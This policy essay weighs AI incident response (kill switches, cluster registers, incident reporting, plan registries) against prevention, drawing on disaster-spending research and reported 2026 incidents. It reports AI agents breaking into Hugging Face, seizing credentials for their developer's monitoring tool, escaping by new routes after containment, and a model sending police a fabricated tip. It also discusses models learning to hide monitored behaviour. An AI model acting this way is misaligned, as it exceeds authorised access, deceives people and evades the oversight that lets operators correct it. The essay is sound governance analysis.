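How a fallback is described seems to matter more than whether one exists. Americans who read that solar geoengineering would leave little more to do about climate change became less supportive of cutting emissions, but a more moderate description did not have this effect. In an April 2024 survey experiment with about 2,500 Americans, some participants read a balanced account of the technology, including its risks. Their average support for cutting emissions did not change significantly, but they were more likely to agree that failing to cut emissions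 now could force people to use unproven and harmful technologies later (by about 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect). They were also less confident that technology could solve the problem without large cuts in emissions.

People who learn about AI kill switches may react in much the same way, as long as officials don't exaggerate what the switches can do. Shutting down the internet to stop a rogue AI sounds at least as alarming as spraying sulphur into the stratosphere. But the comparison may not hold, because most people had never heard of solar geoengineering before these experiments, and reading one short text is very different from living for years in a country with a well-publicised response agency. Cutting emissions also affects what people pay for fuel and electricity, whereas limits on AI training fall first on a few companies. Most importantly, the experiments tested members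 of the public, who do not decide how carefully a laboratory trains its models.

Critics of carbon removal worry more about what governments and companies do. Markusson et al., in *Beyond ‘doing both’*, use the term "mitigation deterrence" for the risk that pursuing carbon removal undermines or delays emissions cuts. People who promote carbon removal often answer that society needs to do both. Markusson et al. consider this answer empty without an account of what doing both means and how to achieve it. They recommend making clear how small a part removal can play compared with cutting emissions.

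Supporters of AI response planning are open to the same criticism, since almost all of them say that prevention comes first. That reassurance means more if it includes an estimate of how many incidents responders could stop, but nobody can currently give a reliable one.

Testing a response can correct an inflated view of it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* gives the example of adding iron to the ocean, which makes plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Critics feared that field experiments would gradually lead to use of the method and weaken the case for cutting emissions. Instead, more than a dozen experiments cast doubt on whether it worked and raised concerns about side effects, and policymakers and funders turned to other methods. Fewer than 10% of experts who favour a mix of carbon removal methods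 now want to include it.

That example supports testing containment measures before relying on them, and publishing the failures. But it is only one case, and the experiments had disappointing results. Successful ones could have raised confidence in the method, just as a successful drill against a weak AI system might raise confidence in responders who would fail against a stronger one.

### Where voters direct the money

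Even if the public does not become complacent, politicians may put money where they think it will win votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examined how the vote for the president's party changed as federal disaster spending changed within each of 3,141 American counties and similar areas. It covered the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and controlled for disaster damage.

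Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, while spending on preparedness had no significant effect. Voters responded only to relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, and not to grants for clearing debris.

This gives politicians little reason to spend before a disaster. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of about $3 billion a year on disaster relief and only $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness saved about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. They acknowledge that these are averages and that additional projects might save less.

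Disaster relief pays people after the damage is done, so voters' support for it does not show that they favour response over prevention in the sense that matters for rogue AI. Healy and Malhotra's category of preparedness covers both prevention, such as flood defences, and readiness to respond, such as training for firefighters and plans for hurricanes. For AI, it would include alignment research, monitoring teams and shutdown exercises. If their findings carry over to AI, voters will reward neither prevention nor response capacity, and both will be short of money until something goes badly wrong.

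Healy and Malhotra also looked at spending meant to improve the response to disasters, such as training for emergency workers. It had no clear effect on later damage, and they suggest that other kinds of preparedness produced the savings. But their estimate is too imprecise to show that spending on response worked less well than the other kinds. They also measured damage to property and crops, which leaves out the lives that emergency workers save.

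Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% of respondents wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Even among Republicans and people with little trust in government, majorities put prevention first. Respondents who had read arguments for both sides preferred prevention by nearly the same margin as those who had read only one side.

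Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may not hear about prevention, because it happens quietly, whereas relief follows a disaster already in the news. They also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Survey answers are weaker evidence than votes because they commit respondents to nothing. But Gilens and colleagues found that local and state ballot measures to fund disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures, so at least some of the support for prevention is real.

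Their definition of prevention is as broad as Healy and Malhotra's definition of preparedness, and it includes warning systems and training for responders. So neither study shows what happens when spending on response competes with spending to stop a disaster from starting. Healy and Malhotra's figures do include a clear case of money shifting from preparing for some dangers to preparing for another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government gave large grants to fire departments, mostly to prepare for terrorism. Total preparedness spending rose, but excluding those grants, it fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election. Healy and Malhotra think the new focus on terrorism probably explains the fall.

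Something similar could happen within AI policy, where specialists are scarce. This is an ordinary trade-off, which the halving rule and the two-scenario formula already cover. It becomes moral hazard only if officials treat a shutdown plan as a reason to stop inspecting laboratories.

### Contained incidents as warnings

Response could also strengthen prevention by letting people survive an incident and learn from it. Many safety laws followed visible harm. Britain passed its Clean Air Act after the Great Smog of London, and governments tightened drug testing after thalidomide caused birth defects. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai argues that humanity becomes more likely to rally to prevent an AI catastrophe as the risk of one rises.

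*AI Safety* (2024) takes this idea to an extreme. It imagines a rock climber who will certainly fall at some point. Chalk on her hands would help her climb higher, so the fall would kill her instead of breaking a few bones. The paper argues that a measure that delays an AI system's first failure could do harm in the same way. If the failure is bound to happen and would do more damage as the system grows more powerful, it is better for it to come early.

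The argument holds if its assumptions are true, but they are strong assumptions. People might use the extra time to make a failure less likely or less harmful. An early failure helps only if it makes people more careful, because otherwise they suffer the small disaster and later the large one.

If the argument holds, it applies more to prevention than to response. A company that fixes minor faults before anyone sees them also removes the warnings they would have given. Responders act after an incident has begun and limit the damage, so the public can still learn from it, but only if someone publishes what happened. A response team that contained incidents quietly would remove the warning along with the harm, and each success might add to a false belief that the problem is under control.

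Living through a disaster may also change fewer minds than expected. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports research on how exposure to natural disasters affects support for preparedness spending. It suggests that people oppose the spending because they lack information or misunderstand it, not because they haven't lived through a disaster. If the same is true of AI, an incident will build more support for prevention when someone explains what caused it and which measure would have stopped it.

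People may also draw the wrong lesson. Many disliked COVID-19 restrictions so much that they turned against emergency powers, as the new limits on American governors show. A mistaken or heavy-handed shutdown during an AI scare could likewise leave voters more hostile to the responders than to the AI.

### The political reaction in 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 offer a test of whether contained incidents lead to prevention, and the most direct support for the idea that they do comes from people inside the industry. By 30 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said he had discussed the need for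 a slowdown.

This was less than two weeks after OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, so the incident may well have helped. But Axios attributes the momentum to a summer of rapid and unsettling gains in AI abilities, which would have alarmed the same people without any break-in. The signatories also knew far more about the technology than most voters, so their reaction is better evidence that incidents influence experts than that they influence the public.

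The public became much more alarmed in September. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a wave of online panic after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, published a post about his resignation, and millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the risk of human extinction. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by calling on senators to meet about the danger, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). Warnings from insiders seem to have frightened more people than the July break-in did, perhaps because the break-in hit another technology company and ordinary people lost nothing.

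By then, company leaders were asking others to restrain them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seems absurd to anyone who has grasped what is at stake. Like people in the experimental race, the leaders seemed to see the danger and keep going because they were afraid of falling behind. None of this suggests that work on kill switches and monitoring had made the companies feel safe.

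The government's main answer was a voluntary accord that the White House and six technology companies signed in September. The companies promise to maintain internal controls and use outside auditors, but the promises are not legally enforceable. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* describes this as asking the companies to "self-police" in place of regulation. The accord shows that public alarm can produce some commitment to prevention, but not that it can produce a binding one. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on whether voluntary safety measures remain effective over time.

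The accord is also not evidence of moral hazard, which would require officials to have rejected regulation because they trusted responders to contain a rogue AI. Reporting on the dispute suggests they had other reasons, including a general reluctance to regulate and the fear that slowing American companies would help China.

In October, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were preparing for the political aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off banking, the internet, electricity or water. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), which reprints the Axios report, says many insiders expect a major incident within six to 12 months. OpenAI told Axios that it runs exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

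The planning described in the report focuses on a public revolt against the companies and on educating members of Congress, and has little to do with containing a rogue AI. Executives believe that regulation has no chance of passing now, and they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after the first disaster. They evidently expect a severe incident to make strict laws possible, which the smaller incidents of the summer did not.

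The report could also support the worry that preparing to respond weakens prevention. People who consider a disaster inevitable have less reason to work on preventing it, and a company that has prepared its message to Congress may fear the disaster less. In the developer's calculation, successful lobbying would reduce the company's loss from an incident but no one else's. If that loss fell from 100 units to 25, the developer would choose a care level of 4 instead of 9. The chance of an incident would double, and because lobbying does nothing to contain one, the total risk would double too. But Axios does not report that any company has cut safety work because of these plans, and the same executives have called for a slowdown.

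The report also relies largely on unnamed insiders. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* and Tom's Hardware both summarise it, so they do not independently confirm it. Not everyone in the field shares the insiders' expectations. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Greg Notch of the security firm Expel, who called Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet "far-fetched".

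The stronger sign of a shift from prevention to response is in Congress. According to the Axios report, Democratic proposals to ban superintelligence or pause advanced AI development are among the most heavy-handed, while a mandatory kill switch has support in both parties and from some companies. This fits Gruetzemacher's view that measures like a kill switch are politically easier than a slowdown. Politicians who want to be seen to act could pass a kill switch law and do nothing more. But a pause might have failed in Congress even without a kill switch proposal, in which case the law would add some response capacity without reducing prevention.

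There is not yet much capacity to rely on. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* cites a report by Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that focuses on safety practices at leading AI companies. The report found that few of the top laboratories have published plans for shutting down a model that resists human control. But moral hazard depends on what people believe, and a law with "kill switch" in its title could reassure voters long before anyone has shown that the switch works. An experiment like those on geoengineering could test this cheaply. Researchers could tell one group of voters about the bill, tell another about the bill and the doubts over whether it would work, tell a third nothing, and ask all three how strongly they support limits on AI training.

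## Measures that serve both aims, and the order in which to build them

A kill switch that people use early prevents some incidents and ends others, so prevention and response don't have to compete for the money that pays for it. A company that trusts its switch and has practised using it can stop a training run on a suspicion, investigate and restart the next day. A company that has never practised might lose a week's work by stopping, so it will tend to wait until it is sure there is a problem.

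The two-scenario model gives an idea of how much a shared measure could help. Suppose, with the same invented curves and a budget of 4 units, that one unit spent on a shared measure does three-quarters as much for prevention as a unit spent only on prevention, and three-quarters as much for response as a unit spent only on response. A planner who spends one unit on the shared measure and three on prevention faces a risk of about 21% if the incident is fast and 12% if it is slow. With q at 50%, the average risk is 16.5%, compared with 18.5% for the best division between separate measures.

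The shared measure also makes sense for people who expect fast incidents. Moving one unit to it is better than putting everything into prevention whenever q is below about 88%, while moving one unit to pure response is better only when q is below 60%. Someone who thinks three in four incidents would be fast should therefore move a whole unit to the shared measure but not to a response team.

### What four shared measures do

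NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The three American agencies deal with technical standards, signals intelligence and civilian cyber defence respectively. "Super intelligence" in the title means any AI, which is how the Trump administration uses the term, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and so get past limits their operator set. A "near-miss" stops short of that but could foreseeably have gone further.

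Several of the practices work both before and after an incident. However, the guidance is for companies, and one of the most useful shared measures, tracking large computing clusters, needs a government. These clusters are data centres with enough specialised chips to train or run an advanced model. Before an incident, a register of clusters helps inspectors notice a training run that nobody approved. After one, responders can use it to find which buildings could be running a copy of the rogue AI and whom to call at each. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted to disconnect infrastructure but had no detailed list of it.

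A register would not show copies on home computers. Officials would also need to know what a cluster's customers are doing to find out whether it is running a rogue model, and a government could use the same access to spy on opponents or foreign companies. The register would also show attackers where the most valuable targets are. One compromise is to record only each cluster's location, capacity and emergency contact, and to let officials inspect what it is running only with a warrant or after a declared incident. Responders would keep most of the benefit, but inspectors would miss some secret training runs.

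Security around model weights lowers both c and g. NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to pay particular attention to any channel through which someone could copy the weights or run the model unmonitored. A company that knows where every copy is can be confident that a shutdown has ended an incident. OpenAI needed ten days to find and stop the last version of the models behind the Hugging Face attack, even though all of them were on computers it controlled.

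Investigators also need the weights as evidence. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, companies should preserve the weights, intermediate versions and logs as far as an investigation requires. A company may therefore have to keep a copy of the rogue system and guard it well. Tight security also has drawbacks, because it can prevent outside researchers from checking a model for faults and it favours the few companies that can afford it.

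Shutdown mechanisms are more useful if companies test them. The agencies want companies to stop the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones and cancel any passwords the agents obtained. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should cover cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. This matters because, in July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach many connected services.

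The switch itself is a target. An agent that gained control of it could shut down the defenders' systems. If work stops whenever a monitor fails, anyone who can break a monitor can stop the company's work. Staff who face repeated false stops may learn to override them.

Incident reporting requires the fewest resources of the four measures. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal reports to a government body from the continuous exchange of safety information, which is meant for collective learning and prevention. A single event can call for both, since the formal report lets officials warn victims and find related incidents, while an account of the cause helps other companies avoid the same mistake. Reports of near-misses serve only prevention, because there is nothing yet to respond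 to.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the deadlines that several governments have set for reporting AI incidents. The European Union's code of practice allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents.

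Actual delays have been much longer. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, states that OpenAI told Australia about the June breach of a Medicare portal (part of Australia's public health scheme, not the American one) 84 days after it happened. In another case, an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody detected it for 72 days. A reporting deadline doesn't help until the company has noticed the incident.

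Reporting can do harm if it shows other attackers how to exploit a flaw, so the technical details may have to stay confidential until someone has fixed it. Reporting can also discourage companies from looking for incidents if they expect punishment for what they find. To address this, the European code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

### When defensive AI adds to the danger

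Companies increasingly use AI to defend against AI. Models can find software flaws for engineers to repair before an incident, and they can sort alerts or trace an intrusion afterwards, as Hugging Face's models did. But a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Training better defensive models may also speed up AI progress in general, and a more dangerous system would then exist sooner.

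In the model, even a small side effect of this kind is enough to cancel the benefit. Suppose that a planner with 4 units moves one of them from prevention to defensive AI, which works only as response. With q at 50%, the risk falls from 20% to 18.75%. But if the defensive work also raises the chance of an incident by more than about 7% of its value, from 25% to 26.7%, the planner would have done better to leave the money in prevention. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real side effect.)

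Safety measures can themselves cause harm, as one clearly did in the summer of 2026. Most of that year's known incidents happened during tests of whether models could hack, which companies run partly to learn which models are dangerous. The agencies seem to have this in mind when they advise companies to use AI to attack their own controls only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. This restriction has few drawbacks. Developers could also favour defensive work that adds few new abilities, such as repairing known flaws, over training models to find new ones.

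If a company retrains a model during recovery to stop behaviour that its monitors caught, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", meaning repairs that neither reinforce what went wrong nor make it harder to detect next time. They don't explain how to achieve this, and it remains a research problem in alignment, so a good response in this case depends on progress in prevention.

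### Spending in two steps

Shared measures will not use the whole budget, and the order in which the rest is spent affects the risk. With q at 50% and 4 units to spend, the best division a planner can make today leaves a risk of 18.5%. The planner could instead spend 2 units on prevention, learn whether an incident would be fast or slow, and then spend the other 2. If it would be fast, the other 2 also go to prevention, and the risk is 20%. If it would be slow, they go to response, and the risk is 11.1%. The average risk is 15.6%.

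This works as well as knowing the speed from the start, because the first 2 units are right in both cases and only the rest has to wait until the speed is known.

The gain depends on being able to build things after the warning.

| What the planner can still build after the warning | Best plan | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and response | 2 units on prevention now, 2 later where they help | 15.6% |
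| Only prevention | About 0.6 units on response now, the rest on prevention | 18.5% |
| Only response | About 3.4 units on prevention now, the rest on response if the answer is slow | 18.5% |
| Neither | The best division, all of it now | 18.5% |

*Illustration with invented numbers, for q = 50% and a budget of 4 units.*

If response takes longer to build than the warning allows, the planner has to start it before learning the speed, and the advantage of waiting disappears. A planner who waits anyway, and then finds that only prevention can still be ready in time, faces a 20% risk, which is higher than if the money had been committed at the start. If the planner pays for a response team that isn't ready in time, the risk in the slow scenario is 33%.

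The planner may not know how long the warning will be. Waiting is still better than committing now if there is at least a 35% chance of having enough time to build response measures, provided the planner can switch to prevention when time is short. If the planner can't tell in advance whether there will be enough time and would choose response regardless, the chance has to be at least 74%.

A warning may also be wrong. If it correctly identifies the speed 80% of the time, a planner who hears "fast" should act as if q were 80%, and one who hears "slow" should act as if q were 20%. The average risk is then 17.4%, so this warning provides a little over a third of the gain from a perfect one. The calculation also assumes that no incident happens while the planner waits. If one did, there would be no response capacity, and 2 units of prevention would leave a risk of 33% at either speed.

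### Which measures have to start first

The time it takes to build a measure therefore matters as much as its value. Recent official measures give a rough idea of how long the paperwork takes. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan asked NIST to add AI to existing incident response practices, and the guidance appeared 15 months later, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Zhang and colleagues report that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a draft guide to generative AI emergencies in December 2024 and the final version in September 2025. California's reporting law took effect about three months after the governor signed it, not counting the time the legislature took to pass it.

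By comparison, OpenAI had 12 days between its first internal alert, on 27 June, and its agents' first action against Hugging Face. Nobody could write a standard in that time, let alone hire and train people to apply it. But OpenAI could have stopped the tests, cancelled passwords and disconnected a server. Those steps can wait for a warning, as long as staff already have the authority to take them.

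This suggests starting with whatever is slow to build and unlikely to be wasted. Alignment research qualifies because it takes years and helps in both scenarios. So do emergency powers, a register of clusters, and equipment that lets a data centre shut down safely. More investigators or spare computing power for defenders can come later.

The slow part of a response is often also the cheap part. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that spending 0.2 units now on legal powers, contracts and drills lets the planner build the rest of the response within the warning period. Even if that spending protects nobody by itself, the average risk falls from 18.5% to 16.4%, because the planner can wait before committing most of the remaining budget. A funder who expects fast incidents might pay for these preparations but not for a full response team.

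### Why response coordination lacks money

Even cheap preparation needs someone to pay for it. Mengesha argues that coordination between responders is a public good, because it benefits society as a whole but its costs fall on a few organisations. As an invented example, suppose a cloud company could spend $50 million a year on staff ready to cut off a rogue system, saving society an average of $200 million a year. If only $5 million of that saving goes to the company, it won't hire the staff, and it may hope that a rival will.

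Companies have other reasons to hold back. A public promise to stop in certain circumstances limits what managers can do later, and vagueness gives companies more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. A badly chosen trigger can also damage trust through false alarms or let harm build up undetected. Monitoring needs steady funding too. Mengesha expects that without it, the indicators will shrink to occasional checks that give no early warning, which will make the effort seem less worthwhile and so harder to fund.

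This explanation is plausible, but Mengesha gives no spending figures, and much of the argument also applies to prevention. When a laboratory delays a model to make it safer, most of the benefit likewise goes to others. However, customers will pay for a model that behaves reliably, so companies earn something back on part of their alignment work. They earn much less from a plan for helping a competitor's victims.

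None of this weakens the case for prevention. Mengesha argues that even prevention that works 99% of the time will eventually fail somewhere, and that a society with no capacity to respond has to rely more and more on prevention even though prevention cannot remove all the risk. Better response would reduce that reliance. Whether the next pound should go to response depends on q and on what else the money could buy, and Mengesha's argument doesn't establish either.

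### How a registry of plans would work

Mengesha's remedy is the Scenario Response Registry, where organisations would file their plans for a set of published scenarios. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and its membership would rotate so that no company or agency could control it. The plans would follow a standard format so that the authority running the registry could compare them and point out gaps and overlaps. The authority would revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents, and could publish them widely while restricting access to the plans, which a rogue system or a criminal could exploit.

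An invented example shows what such a comparison could reveal. A model has copied itself to rented servers. Its developer plans to confirm the escape within 24 hours and then tell the government. The government plans to issue a shutdown order within 48 hours of confirmation, and the cloud company plans to cut off the servers within 12 hours of receiving the order. Each plan looks reasonable, but together they could take up to 84 hours. If the developer could alert the cloud company directly, and the company agreed to suspend suspicious accounts while it waited for the order, the servers could be offline within 36 hours.

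Mengesha takes this approach from other fields. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for classifying nuclear accidents, so nobody has to argue about terms in a crisis. Those systems developed over decades, partly by learning from disasters. Mengesha thinks there may not be time to learn so slowly with AI and proposes starting with whoever is willing, in one country or one industry, since participants can learn what to expect from each other even from a partial exchange of plans.

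### Whether companies would keep to their plans

Mengesha acknowledges that companies could file impressive plans they have no ability or intention to carry out. Others might treat the filing itself as preparation. The proposed remedies include easier regulation or access to public computing for companies with good plans, and bonds that a company forfeits if it fails to act when its trigger is met.

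A bond has to be large to work. Suppose a company would lose $300 million in business by carrying out its plan, and there is only a 50% chance that outsiders would ever learn that the plan's trigger had been met. (These numbers are invented and leave out any damage the incident might do to the company itself.) With a $200 million bond, the company's expected loss from breaking its promise is $100 million, so it saves money by doing nothing. The bond would have to exceed $600 million to change that, or $300 million if outsiders were certain to find out. Independent monitoring can therefore make promises more credible at less cost than a bigger bond.

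Promises can also depend on what rivals do. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has reserved the option of lowering its required safeguards if another developer passes the same threshold without them. This condition is at least public, so other organisations can plan for it. But it means that one company's failure to keep a safeguard could allow another to lower its own.

The incidents of 2026 are mixed evidence on whether companies will stop work at their own expense. OpenAI and Anthropic did suspend tests and training, but they did so after real breaches and under heavy public attention. When the first alert came in June, OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop. A written plan would have helped then only if its trigger had been clear enough to leave the people on call with no choice.

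Legal duties are not always clear either. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* states that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and has not said whether it reported the Australian breach to the European Union's AI Office. The institute suggests that uncertainty about what the law covers may be part of the reason. Even under the health regulations that Mengesha holds up as a model, countries have promised more than they are able to carry out.

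Plans are most likely to work when outsiders can observe the trigger and the first step is small enough to take on suspicion alone. Pausing one test for a day is small enough, but responders should be wary of depending on a promise to withdraw a company's best-selling model, because that is too disruptive to do on suspicion.

### What the American and Chinese governments have done

The October guidance includes a version of Mengesha's idea for a single company. The agencies recommend a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, with systems to enforce it automatically. This could help with incidents that happen too fast for people to respond, a concern that participants at NIST's workshop also raised. But the guidance doesn't require companies to compare their plans with those of cloud providers or government agencies, so the gap between organisations remains.

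Some of the advice closely fits OpenAI's mistakes. The agencies want companies to agree in advance on how to judge an incident's severity, and to restart agents only after checking that the new controls work, for example by replaying the incident. But a replay might not have helped OpenAI in July, because its agents got out by a new route after responders had closed the old ones.

The guidance is less useful to victims. The column in TechRadar points out that the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, whereas the outside organisations that agents reached in 2026 were doing neither at the time. The column estimates that the leading companies disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, that the true number is probably above 80, and that about half reached an outside party. The definition of a control incident also excludes actions that an attacker tricked an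 agent into taking. That makes sense for finding the cause, but a hospital under attack needs the same defences whether or not the agent was tricked.

Compliance with the practices is voluntary. In National Law Review, a lawyer who contributes to a NIST working group predicts that they will become the benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably. No court has yet had to decide this, but if courts and insurers do use the practices that way, ignoring them could become expensive without any new law.

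China includes AI in its general emergency system. Zhang and colleagues report that the national plan of February 2025 names AI security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". The text printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2025) puts prevention first and calls for combining it with emergency response. It divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to social security. None of the four definitions mentions AI, though cybersecurity incidents are listed under accidents.

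TC260's guide fills in some of the detail for companies that provide generative AI, sorting incidents into ten types and four levels of severity and describing what to do at four stages, from prevention to recovery. Zhang and colleagues think that China's current rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security, and they want developers to test for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safeguards. They compare their proposals to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. China already has officials who know how to coordinate a response to a flood or an epidemic, which may help it prepare a response to AI incidents sooner, but that experience doesn't include finding copies of a model.

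### Which laws experts think could work

A plan for what to build first also has to account for what governments will agree to. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND study in which 24 American experts in AI technology and policy judged whether 11 kinds of legal and policy measure were desirable and feasible as ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely. The study ran for three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions each round and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers.

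The experts were not optimistic about most of the measures, and became more sceptical about their feasibility as the rounds went on. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary safety standards, as the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop AI as the least. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

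This is encouraging for anyone who wants to begin with disclosure, which is one of the shared measures. Romanosky and colleagues suggest legal protection for researchers who look for faults, which would be quick to introduce and useful at any q. But there were only 24 experts, all American, and they gave their answers in January and February 2025, well before agents broke into Hugging Face. They may also have rated mandates low more because they doubted Congress would pass them than because they doubted the mandates would work.

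*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a larger study, a Delphi study of 272 experts from many countries held in late 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, one implication of the study is that voluntary action by developers needs rules and enforcement behind it. The two findings point in different directions but are compatible, since a necessary measure can still be unlikely to pass.

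Legislation is slow, which is a reason to start drafting it early. Companies can adopt voluntary standards and share reports of near-misses now, and legislators would learn from those reports which rules companies keep and which they ignore. If a serious incident then makes mandatory rules politically possible, a government with a tested draft could act within weeks, while one starting from nothing might need another 15 months just to produce guidance.
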